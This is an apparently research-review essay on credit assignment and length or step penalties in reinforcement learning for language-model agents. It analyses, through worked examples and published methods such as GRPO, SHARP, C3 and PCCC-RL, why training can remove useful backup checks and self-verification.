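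For comparison, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or exactly repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. Looking around satisfied the rule because the environment returns a description, which counts as an effect, and it became more frequent. Success in seen rooms was 7.6% before training. After 60 iterations, it was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model, with each of these three figures coming from a single training run. Rewarding steps for having the right form can fill runs with empty checks, and the decision model correctly discouraged them in ALFWorld.

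However, a useful backup would probably get a low average score on the same question. When check B finds a correct record, it brings the task no closer to completion. The decision model would register a clear benefit only in the 9 runs per 1,000 where B exposes an error that A missed.

A small gap in scores would be enough to outweigh B's value. If nearly all runs use only check A, the success rate is 0.99 and the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.1. Performing B then raises the expected GRPO advantage by about 0.09 in a very large group, and by less in a group of eight. Since σ cannot exceed 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1, a step with a credit weight of 1 loses at least 0.09 if it scores 0.045 below the step that would have replaced it. In the first ALFWorld iteration, looking and examining averaged 0.09 and all steps averaged 0.15, a gap of 0.06.

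Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the credit is an auxiliary objective that "can change what the policy converges to". Each step gets credit only for its own score, not for later consequences. This works better for a walk to an unexplored room than for a check, whose value lies in what the agent does after finding an error.

A version of this problem occurred on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored far below searches, and training on these credits led the agent to buy less often. In a pilot run, the number of runs with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations. The remedy was to compare each step only with steps of the same kind. The credits for purchases in a group then sum to zero, so they favour good purchases over bad ones without making purchases as a whole more or less likely.

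Treating database queries as a separate kind of action would protect check B in the same way. The outcome reward would then determine how often the agent makes them. But Fan and colleagues recommend this change when actions that complete the task score below average. A backup check doesn't complete the task, so a developer following that advice could overlook the check.

### Removing an agent from a team

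In a team of language-model agents, the backup may be a separate agent that reviews another's work. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains such teams. One model plays every role: a planner divides up the task and workers carry out the parts with tools. The name refers to Shapley values, and the paper gives the Shapley formula, but it treats the full calculation as intractable and uses this credit for worker m instead:

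$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

Here R(τ) is 1 if the team's answer is right and 0 otherwise, and τ^∖m is the same run with worker m masked out. This is leave-one-out credit. If checks A and B were two reviewers, the second would receive zero credit in most runs and 0.009 on average, compared with its Shapley credit of 0.0495.

Despite the zeros, the second reviewer receives a reward in the 990 successful runs in which it made no difference, because every agent in the team also receives the shared reward for a correct answer, plus a reward for valid tool calls.

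The idea of rewarding an agent for the difference it makes is much older than language models. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier forms. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, compare the team's result with the result it would have had if a fixed default had replaced one agent's action. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, compare an agent's action with the average over all the actions it could have taken at that moment.

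When the default action is "do nothing", a second reviewer's difference reward is its leave-one-out credit. COMA's credit is the ordinary advantage. Neither discourages a useful backup, as in the calculation for check B, and neither does a SHARP worker's credit.

The planner is in a different position, because it decides which workers to call. Its credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. A reviewer with little credit of its own drags that average down. Suppose a team has one worker who makes the payment change, without whom the task always fails, and the planner can add one or two reviewers:

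| Reviewers | Success rate | Average worker credit | Sum of worker credits | Sum of Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Two | 0.999 | 0.339 | 1.017 | 0.999 |

Each reviewer improves the result but lowers the planner's credit, which is the average of the workers' credits. The second reviewer raises the shared reward by 0.009 but lowers that average by 0.201, so the planner would gain from calling it only if the shared reward had more than 22 times the weight of the planner's credit. For the first reviewer, which prevents nine failures in ten, the ratio would have to be above 4. Summing the workers' credits instead of averaging them would fix the problem for the first reviewer but not the second. Shapley credits would fix it for both, because they sum to the success rate.

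On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward. After training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and about 83% had zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these zero-credit calls could be redundant and calls for "more aggressive pruning of low-utility execution paths". Some pruning is probably justified, since most of the calls were searches and many may have found nothing useful. But an idle worker and a good backup both get zero credit in a typical run, so pruning based on zero credit would remove both.

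Chen and colleagues object to deletion for a different reason. Agents in a team read one another's messages, so removing one agent changes what the others see. Their main target is *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, which removes one agent's message before a second agent answers, but the objection applies to any method that leaves a gap where a message used to be. They bound the resulting error in the credit, B, as follows:

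$$|B| \le \mathrm{osc}(V) \times \mathrm{TV}$$

V is the expected reward given what a later agent reads, and osc(V) is the difference between its highest and lowest values. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the deletion changes the distribution of what the later agent reads, on a scale from 0 to 1. If prompts copy messages word for word and the deleted agent never sends an empty message, TV is 1. Collecting more runs doesn't reduce the error, but the error is zero if no later agent reads the message.

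An agent that expects two reviews and finds one of them blank might repeat the check itself, which would make the missing reviewer look less useful than it was. It might also take the blank as a sign of failure and abandon a correct answer, which would make the reviewer look more useful. The error is the same for every message the reviewer could have written at that point, so it affects comparisons between agents but not the ranking of good and bad reviews. SHARP's planner credit is exposed to this error because it combines the credits of different agents.

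Deletion is still the right comparison for deciding whether to keep a reviewer, but a fair test would also require telling the remaining agents that they have no second reviewer, so that they don't wait for a message that never comes.

### Replacing a step and continuing from there

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, replaces a message rather than deleting it. It returns to the point where an agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. The credit for a message is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. This works when the recorded text contains everything that affects what follows, as it does in their mathematics teams.

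The estimates are fairly accurate. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 separate continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, and a model trained to predict the rewards reached only 0.29. When used to train a two-agent team, C3 raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that scored whole runs.

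If a reviewer always writes a review, C3 measures whether a given review was better than the same agent's other reviews. When the payment record is right, every sensible review leads to the same result and gets zero credit. When the first reviewer has missed an error, a review that catches it gets positive credit and one that misses it gets negative credit. Training with C3 therefore improves the reviews, but C3 can't measure whether the team needs the reviewer. If skipping the review is one of the alternatives, the average credit for performing it equals the ordinary advantage, and training makes a useful backup review more frequent.

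Chen and colleagues also have evidence that fits the earlier calculation of how backups reduce each other's credit. They compared a team of a planner and a solver with a team that also had a verifier. With the verifier, the variance in true value between alternative plans fell from 0.077 to 0.014, while the noise in the estimates rose from 0.023 to 0.038. A plausible reason for the fall is that later agents can repair a poor plan, so the choice of plan matters less. But the solver also received different instructions in the larger team, so the verifier may not explain the whole change.

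Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, apply replacement to a single agent that answers questions from several documents. The agent can search, read, verify or give a final answer. Verifying means asking whether a passage it has found supports a particular claim. A run scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct. They criticise scoring intermediate steps because "a step can look entirely reasonable and still change nothing about the outcome". This is what went wrong with Fan and colleagues' rule.

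PCCC-RL restores the tools to their state before a decision and runs two continuations, one with the agent's action and one with an alternative. The same frozen policy completes both, and the difference in score, D, is a sample of the action's credit. A verification gets 0 if both continuations get the same score, 1 if only the continuation with the verification succeeds, and −1 if only the one with the alternative does. The method chooses the alternative without using the agent's action, so the average update equals the gradient of the original objective, and a backup that improves the result becomes more likely on average. The objective penalizes unsupported claims and attempts to read the evaluator's data, but not extra steps.

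Replaying every decision would be expensive, so a second model predicts each action's credit, d, and PCCC-RL replays an action only with probability q. The credit is then

$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where S is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q compensates for the actions that the method didn't replay, so the credit is right on average even if the predictions are wrong.

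Credit for a check like B can be right on average and still be very noisy. Suppose that the alternative is to skip B, the predictor correctly gives B a credit of 0.009, and q is 0.05. B's credit is close to zero in most runs, but nearly 20 when the method replays a pivotal run. Getting the estimate two standard errors above zero would take about 8,800 uses of the check and about 440 replays, the same number of replays as without a predictor. Capping large credits to stabilize training would reduce the ones that show the check's value.

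The rule for spending the replay budget also gives fewer replays to checks that rarely decide the outcome, because it favours decisions whose outcomes are hard to predict. Other things being equal, it would replay B less than a fifth as often as a step that decides the outcome half the time. PCCC-RL scored 56.71% on HotpotQA and 36.82% on MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require linking facts across documents. Those scores were 4.19 and 3.86 points above a method that used the same amount of replay but trained a step scorer on the results.

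Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, uses similar operations to diagnose failures and does not produce a training reward. Resampling a step also changes the later steps, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still changes the failure rate by more than chance, and calls it the point of commitment.

Starting from failures makes a missing check easy to see, as long as the agent still sometimes runs that check. Suppose the agent has made an error in the payment record, skipped both checks and finished. If resampling the decision to finish leads it to run check B half the time, the failure rate drops from 100% to 55%, and the tool identifies the decision to finish without B as the point of commitment. Once training has removed B completely, resampling never produces it, so the omission no longer shows up. A developer who suspects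 the omission can use another of the tool's operations to force the check and observe the result.

The table assumes that the agent performs the backup after another check that usually catches the same errors.

| Method | Credit to a backup check | Does it penalize redundancy? |
|---|---|---|
| TrajEvolve (Wen and colleagues) | Full credit if the check only gathers information; otherwise credit only if the task fails without it and the steps already found redundant | Yes, by the share of redundant steps in a successful run |
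| Decision-model credit (Fan and colleagues) | Probably below average whenever it finds nothing | In effect, unless it compares checks only with other checks |
| Rule credit (Fan and colleagues) | Full credit, even for an empty check | Only exact repeats with the same result |
| Difference rewards | 1 in pivotal runs, otherwise 0 | No |
| COMA | The ordinary advantage | No |
| SHARP (*Who Deserves the Reward?*) | 1 in pivotal runs, otherwise 0, plus the shared reward | Not for the reviewer, but the planner loses credit by calling it |
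| C3 (Chen and colleagues) | Its result compared with those of the same agent's alternatives | No |
| PCCC-RL (Meng and colleagues) | Usually near 0, occasionally very large, and correct on average | No |
| Causal Agent Replay (Shah) | None in training; it can identify a skipped check after a failure | No |

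## When a cost on steps removes a check worth keeping

When training doesn't penalize checking, most credit assignment methods make a useful backup check more frequent. But many training setups penalize steps, either explicitly or through some other part of their design. An agent trained to maximize reward will then keep a check only if the failures it prevents would lose more reward than the check does, even when credit is perfectly accurate.

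### The break-even condition

Check B changes the result of a payment run only if the agent makes an error, check A misses it and B catches it. Multiplying these three rates by the loss from one failure gives the average loss that B prevents, so B is worth keeping if

$$\text{cost of B} < \text{error rate} \times \text{A's miss rate} \times \text{B's catch rate} \times \text{loss}$$

A failure in training costs 1, so the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.009. Suppose that training deducts 0.02 for every check, and that a check really does cost about that much in use, where a wrong payment record does 100 times as much damage as the training reward assumes:

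| Checks performed | Success rate | Average reward in training | Average cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.00 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Both | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.14 |

Training favours keeping only one check. Dropping B avoids a penalty of 0.02 and loses only 0.009, but A is then worth 0.09, so it stays. Any penalty between 0.009 and 0.09 has the same effect, and a larger one removes both checks. A and B are equally good, so quality has little to do with which one remains. If the agent decides separately whether to run each check, the one it runs less often at the start disappears, because frequent use of the other leaves it fewer errors to catch.

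In use, B prevents an average loss of 0.9 per run at a cost of 0.02, so training should not have removed it. The credit assigned to B was correct for the training reward, but that reward set the loss from a failure too low. With these values, removing B is a mistake whenever a failure causes more than about 2.2 times as much loss in use as in training.

If B shares all of A's blind spots, it has no value, and removing it is right however large the loss from a failure. If B shares only some of them, it can be worth keeping. At a loss of 100 per failure, B is worth the extra step if it catches just 2% of the errors that get past A. Removing B would also be right at any loss if it wrongly "corrected" a good record in 1% of runs, because it would then cause slightly more failures than it prevented.

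*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes a real step penalty of this kind, used to train an assistant that looks up portfolios, funds and market data for financial advisers. Part of the assistant's reward is an efficiency score, which starts at 1 and falls with each step beyond the shortest correct run that an annotator recorded. The stated aim is to avoid "redundant confirmation calls that inflate latency". If the shortest run has three steps, one extra call lowers the score by a third of a point. A call that works like check B, adding 0.009 to the success rate, would lose far more reward than it gained.

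The same reward deducts 10 points for breaking a financial regulation, so an extra call breaks even if it prevents one violation in 30 runs but lowers the expected score if it prevents only one in 1,000. The annotators strongly influence which checks survive, because a check in their recorded run isn't penalized, and leaving out a required call lowers another part of the score. Some of the penalized calls were probably wasteful, since task completion fell by 3 percentage points and tool errors rose by 2 when Liu removed the efficiency score.

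Other designs charge most for extra steps on tasks that the model finds easy. *Think Dense, Not Long*, for example, multiplies its length signal by the share of runs that succeed, so the pressure is weakest on hard problems; *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) applies it only to correct answers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give each correct answer a bonus that shrinks with its length:

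$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\text{length}^{\gamma}}$$

With the paper's illustrative settings of α = 4 and γ = 0.5, adding a 100-token check to a 300-token answer adds a penalty of 0.031, while adding it to a 7,000-token answer adds only 0.0003. A check worth 0.009 would therefore be kept in the long answer but not in the short one. This makes sense if mistakes matter little in short tasks. But changing a payment record is a short, easy task at which the agent nearly always succeeds, and a mistake can be expensive.

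### Costs hidden in the training set-up

A developer can penalize checking without intending to. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying the reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, adding B as an extra step changes the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98901. The delay lowers the expected reward slightly more than B raises it, so an agent trained this way would drop B but keep its last remaining check. The break-even discount factor is about 0.991. GRPO in its usual form avoids this penalty because it gives every token the undiscounted result of the run.

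A limit on turns or text length is more common, and a run fails if the agent reaches the limit before it finishes. The simplest length penalty in *DLER* (2025) gives zero reward to any response above a set length. Ling and colleagues' set-up has the same effect, because a cut-off answer has no final result to mark. In the payment example, B lowers the average reward if it pushes more than about 0.9% of runs over the limit.

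Rechecking does use up the available tokens. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model a limit of 8,192 tokens and examined the responses that reached the limit before the model had finished thinking. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, 23.2% of these responses already contained an answer equivalent to the correct one. About 61% of the text in those responses came after that answer, and such text was mostly rechecking. The model had apparently solved these problems but failed because it kept going until it reached the limit.

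The token limit in training may be far tighter than the one in use. Ling and colleagues trained with a limit of 2,000 tokens and tested with one of about 37,000. A check that often causes a failure under the training limit may almost never do so in use, but the training reward reflects only the training limit.

GRPO's handling of length wouldn't remove B by itself, though it looks like another hidden penalty on steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each run's update by the number of tokens in the run. Short correct answers therefore receive a stronger push per token than long correct ones, and long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty than short wrong ones. If B adds the same number of tokens whether or not the run succeeds, runs with B still have an above-average reward, and dividing by a greater length weakens the push towards B without reversing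 it.

### Drift when a check makes no difference

If every training task uses the same currency and the currency check, C, carries no penalty, training neither encourages nor discourages it. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when rewards are 0 or 1, a model whose answers are all correct gets the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them. An agent that always performs C therefore earns the same reward as one that never does.

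A single update can still change how often C appears. Suppose the only failed run in a group of 16 included C but failed for an unrelated reason. Its advantage is −3.87, so the update makes C less likely. If the failed run in another group skipped C, the update makes C more likely. These changes cancel on average but not exactly, so the frequency of C drifts randomly. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about correct lines of reasoning under GRPO, whose relative frequencies have no systematic tendency to change but can still shift through random sampling.

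Lochab and colleagues argue for a stronger effect, in which common correct answers displace rare ones even on average. They tested this with a small artificial policy that chose from a list of outputs, three of them correct. When all outputs started with equal probability, GRPO concentrated on one of the correct ones, and chance determined which. The result depends on treating each complete answer as a single option with its own adjustable score, so options sampled more often receive more updates. If the agent decides on C separately from the rest of its work, the average update is exactly zero and only the random wandering remains. A language model fits neither description exactly, because the same parameters affect all its decisions.

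On both accounts, a check will be slow to return once it has become rare. If the agent performs C in 1% of runs, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain it. A developer who then added payments in several currencies would have to wait for the agent to try C in a run where it mattered.

Reasoning can also shrink without an explicit length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that response length fell almost to zero under plain GRPO. The paper attributes this to the model learning that terse answers were enough to earn the outcome reward, so it may not be drift. The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer under a similar reward, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task and the starting model.

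Check B is better protected than C as long as running it carries no penalty, because the 9 pivotal runs per 1,000 push its frequency back up after a chance decline. A penalty below 0.009 should leave that protection in place, but GRPO can turn a small penalty into a large one.

### How GRPO can magnify a small penalty

The cause is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight payment runs all perform A, and four of them also perform B. All eight succeed, and each use of B carries a penalty of 0.02, so the rewards are 0.98 with B and 1 without it. (Any penalty for A is the same in every run, so subtracting the average removes it.) The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, which gives advantages of −1 with B and +1 without. The update is the same as if all four runs with B had failed.

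Now reduce the penalty to 0.0001. The standard deviation falls to 0.00005, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. The size of the penalty has cancelled out. Chang and colleagues derive this for a group of correct answers that differ only in length. If L is the length that the penalty applies to and β is the penalty per token, then

$$A_i = \frac{-\beta(L_i-\mu_L)}{\beta\sigma_L+\epsilon} \approx -\frac{L_i-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

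where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and β matters only if ε is not much smaller than βσ_L. In the recommendation system of Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the constant is 0.0001. With that value, a penalty of 0.0001 gives advantages of −0.33 and +0.33, while a penalty of 0.02 still gives −0.99 and +0.99.

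The effect is larger when the group splits unevenly. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) proves that if all N runs are correct and one incurs any extra penalty, however small, its advantage is −√(N−1). In a group of eight this is −2.65, the same as for a single failure among seven successes. Conversely, if seven runs perform B and one skips it, that one gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. A check that the agent performs in every run is safe for now, because every run receives the same penalty, but once a single run skips the check, training strongly reinforces skipping it.

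Groups with a failure could in principle make up for this. The following table gives the advantages at a penalty of 0.02, still with four runs of each kind:

| Failures in the group | Share of groups | Correct runs with B | Correct runs without B | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | −1 | +1 | – |
| One, in a run without B | 3.9% | +0.35 | +0.41 | −2.64 |
| One, in a run with B | 0.4% | +0.34 | +0.40 | −2.64 |

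The remaining 0.1% of groups have more than one failure. When a run without B fails, the four runs without B have an average advantage of −0.35, and the runs with B average about 0.70 higher than that. In groups without a failure, which are about 25 times as common, runs with B average 2 lower than runs without it. Over all groups, runs with B average about 1.9 lower.

At a penalty of 0.02, removing B increases the training reward, since B is worth only 0.009 in training. At a penalty of 0.0001, B is worth 90 times the penalty even in training, so removing it lowers the reward. But the difference in advantage is still about −1.9 if ε is negligible and −0.6 if ε is 0.0001, so GRPO would still remove B.

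Dr. GRPO, the variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes, does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group where all eight runs succeed, a penalty of 0.0001 then gives advantages of −0.00005 and +0.00005. In the group where one run without B fails, the runs with B get about +0.125 and the failed run about −0.875. The rare failures far outweigh the small penalty, so on average B becomes more likely. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that when the reward is just success or failure, the expected update without the division follows the gradient of the average success rate, scaled by (G − 1)/G for a group of G runs. The same argument applies when the reward includes a penalty, so training removes B exactly when its penalty exceeds 0.009.

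Some methods instead discard every group that doesn't contain both a success and a failure. Chang and colleagues chose one of these, DAPO, partly to avoid the cancelled penalty. In the payment example, discarding those groups removes most of the evidence about B's cost and keeps the evidence about its benefit:

| Treatment of the group's rewards | Penalty above which B becomes less frequent |
|---|---|
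| Divide by the standard deviation, with ε = 0.0001 | About 0.000003 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.009 |
| Divide, but use only groups with both successes and failures | About 0.2 |

Discarding groups thus errs in B's favour, keeping it at more than 20 times the penalty that its value in training would justify.

These calculated figures assume that only B makes the rewards of successful runs differ. If the penalty is on tokens, other differences in length add to the standard deviation and dilute B's effect. For example, if B adds 100 tokens and lengths vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 500, the gap between runs with and without B in a group without failures shrinks from 2 to about 0.2. That is still about seven times the average push in B's favour from groups with failures, but B would disappear much more slowly.

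The available experiments suggest caution about the size of the effect. Chang and colleagues compared two penalties under GRPO, one 2.5 times the other. With the smaller penalty, accuracy improved by 4.0% more and response length fell by 4.4% less. The size of the penalty therefore still mattered, probably because many of their groups contained wrong answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between ways of normalizing the updates in short runs with a one-billion-parameter model. That is unsurprising for rewards of 0 and 1, because Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that with such rewards and groups of eight, the division changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 between informative groups. The division can enormously magnify small differences between fractional rewards, but they describe this as a worst case, since their own training with fractional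 rewards mostly worked.

Length penalties can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with six answers, three correct and three wrong. A length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct answer drops from 1 to −0.17. *DRPO* says that similar problems arise in methods without the division. But a negative advantage for a successful run isn't necessarily a mistake. If B weren't worth its cost, successful runs with B should score below successful runs without it. Training treats the check correctly if the advantages, averaged over successes and failures, favor B when it is worth its cost and disfavor it when it isn't.

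Dividing by the standard deviation also limits what a developer can achieve by penalizing failures more heavily. Suppose the reward for a wrong payment record is −99 instead of 0, to match the damage in use. A single failure in a group of eight still gets an advantage of about −2.65, because the standard deviation grows along with the loss. Groups without failures don't change, so GRPO would still remove B at a penalty of 0.02. Without the division, B's value would rise to 0.9 and training would keep it.

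Liu used groups of eight and divided by the standard deviation. Deducting 5 points for breaking a regulation was not enough, and deducting 20 worked no better than deducting 10. This is consistent with a ceiling on the penalty's effect, though 10 points may simply have been enough.

### Rare failures and forgotten dangers

The payment agent makes an error in one run in ten, which is often enough for the checks' effects to influence training. If it made one in 10,000, B would be pivotal in 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.000009 of runs, or about one in 111,000. Its value in training would fall to 0.000009, which is less than almost any penalty a developer would set.

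Rarity also lowers B's value in use. With a penalty of 0.02 per check, B is worth performing only if the harm from a failure is more than about 2,200 times the value training assigns to it. At 10,000 times, B would be worth 0.09 per run, so removing it would be a mistake. If the failure were only a minor inconvenience, removing B would be right.

There is also about a 41% chance that 100,000 runs with B will include no pivotal run. Liu trained on somewhat more than 10,000 queries with eight runs each, so one pass through the data is roughly 80,000 runs, and a check like B would be pivotal less than once on average. Estimating its credit to two standard errors would take about 440,000 runs, a thousand times as many as in the original example. GRPO also slightly underestimates the penalty for a rare failure, partly because the failed run lowers the average it is compared with. In a group of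 eight, the failed run's advantage before scaling is −0.875 instead of nearly −1. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows this underestimation for easy tasks in general.

An agent can also learn to avoid a danger and later forget to avoid it, because avoiding the danger removes the examples that taught it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) is an early account of this in deep Q-networks, which predict the future reward of each possible action and learn from a store of past experience. In the paper's simplest game, a player walks along a hill and earns more for standing higher, but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began moving uphill regardless of the player's position, and the player fell again.

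This happened because a successful agent rarely falls. Safe steps replace the old falls in its stored experience, until nothing in the data discourages walking off the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the data no longer contains any falls to penalize. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the network on its past catastrophes more often, but it did no better than the ordinary network.

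Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It learns from equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, and it never discards the dangerous ones. Training subtracts λ times this probability from the value of entering a situation. If the best policy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, and the fear model is accurate, the average reward falls by at most λε.

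In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model that reacted only five steps before the pole fell was too late to prevent it, so a longer warning was needed. Agents earned more reward in the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. They lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been accepting catastrophes in exchange for reward.

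A useful check can hide the evidence of its own value in much the same way. While the agent performs B, errors that get past A rarely become failures. GRPO learns from fresh runs and doesn't store old ones, so it has no record of failures from before the agent learned to check. When errors are common this does little harm, because skipping B soon brings the failures back. With one error in 10,000 runs, the failures could take a very long time to return. Suppose the agent now performs B in only 1% of runs. A group of eight runs can show B's benefit only if one run fails without B and another performs B, which happens in about one in 180,000 groups.

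Lipton and colleagues' agents forgot something that the reward still favoured, whereas an agent that drops B because of a step penalty may be following its reward correctly. Preserving examples of old failures would help prevent forgetting, but it wouldn't make B worthwhile under a reward that understates the damage.

Later researchers have developed fear as a training signal. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) cites work that uses fear as a barrier around dangerous states in continuous control, and work that combines a "fear field" with constraints on the agent's actions. It also cites psychological research on extinction, in which a person's learned fear fades when the danger stops following the warning.

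## What length penalties do to self-checking in reasoning models

The payment agent is invented, but researchers have measured how often checks by real reasoning models change anything. These models write out their working before they answer, and much of that working goes back over results they already have. Developers often train them with length penalties to make them cheaper to run, so researchers can also study how such training affects checking.

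### How often rechecking changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 runs from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to mark every line where a run arrived at a possible final answer, and they call the text between two consecutive answers a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged, right or wrong, and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

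This case against rechecking is weaker than it looks, because check B in the payment example would produce similar figures. Check B finds an error in 9 runs per 1,000, so more than 99% of its uses are confirmatory.

The low corrective share also counts each reflection separately, and a run can contain many. On Math500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached an answer an average of 6.9 times per run, which means about six reflections followed the first answer. Accuracy rose from 92.2% for first answers to 97.4% for final ones, so a net gain of one correction per 114 reflections cut errors by two thirds.

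Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the reflections. They trained a small detector to recognize a possible answer and ended the reasoning as soon as one appeared. The table gives the error rates for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | First answers | Reasoning stopped at the first answer | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.3% | 23.1% | 19.7% |
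| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 22.1% | 17.9% |
| AMC | 8.4% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Math500 | 7.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

The first two columns would match if the labelling and the detector were both perfect. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the labelled answers, so labelling mistakes could account for part of the apparent gain from reflection. The middle column better measures how much reflection helps, because the experiment actually removed it. Stopping early more than doubled the error rate on Math500 but raised it by less than a quarter on AIME 2024.

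Rechecking therefore seems to remove the largest share of errors on problems that the model nearly always gets right. The other models show the same pattern. Averaged over all eight, final answers had 42% fewer errors than first answers on Math500, but only 2% fewer on AIME 2024. Reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones may be the right approach if failures on easy tasks have serious consequences, though Kang and colleagues regard it as a flaw. Penalties that are strongest on easy tasks would remove rechecking there first.

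### What reflection contributes as training material

Reflection can also be useful in training even when it changes nothing in the run where it occurs. To test this, Kang and colleagues took correct runs in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. The model that had written each run then finished it from the cut. This produced six sets of examples, each with 28 million tokens. They used these sets to train two ordinary language models to imitate the runs, without reinforcement learning.

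Models trained on the Qwen3-8B runs with the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the runs with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. With runs from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which better first answers accounted for 2.65.

Removing reflection from a finished model can't reveal this benefit, because the model has already learned from the reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection exposed the models to more ways of approaching each problem, which is plausible but untested. The result is still notable because the examples with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems, 3,405 instead of 6,754, to keep the number of tokens equal. This experiment doesn't show whether a length penalty in reinforcement learning sacrifices the same benefit.

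Teaching models to correct themselves proved much harder. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed, and the chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. These models answered most problems wrongly, so their reflections had plenty of errors to correct but were rarely corrective because they missed them. Check B catches 90% of the errors it meets, but it is rarely corrective because it meets few. A low share of corrective reflections can therefore mean either that a check misses errors or that it has few to catch.

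Reinforcement learning didn't help much with correction either. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while reflection contributed an extra 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Counting checks under a length penalty

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, introduced a family of training methods called LASER. The basic version gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and a bonus of 0.5 for a correct answer within a target length. Rechecking raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on Math500 from 94.4% to 97.4%. If rechecking gives that gain but pushes the response past the target, the expected reward is 0.96 with rechecking and 1.39 without it, so training favours dropping it. If the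 response stays within the target either way, rechecking doesn't lose the bonus, so training favours keeping it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tracked two measures of checking while they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One was how often seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", appeared per token. This frequency fell markedly as responses became shorter, then rose again later in training while responses stayed short. The rise is consistent with a bonus that doesn't penalize checks within the target length, though other explanations are possible.

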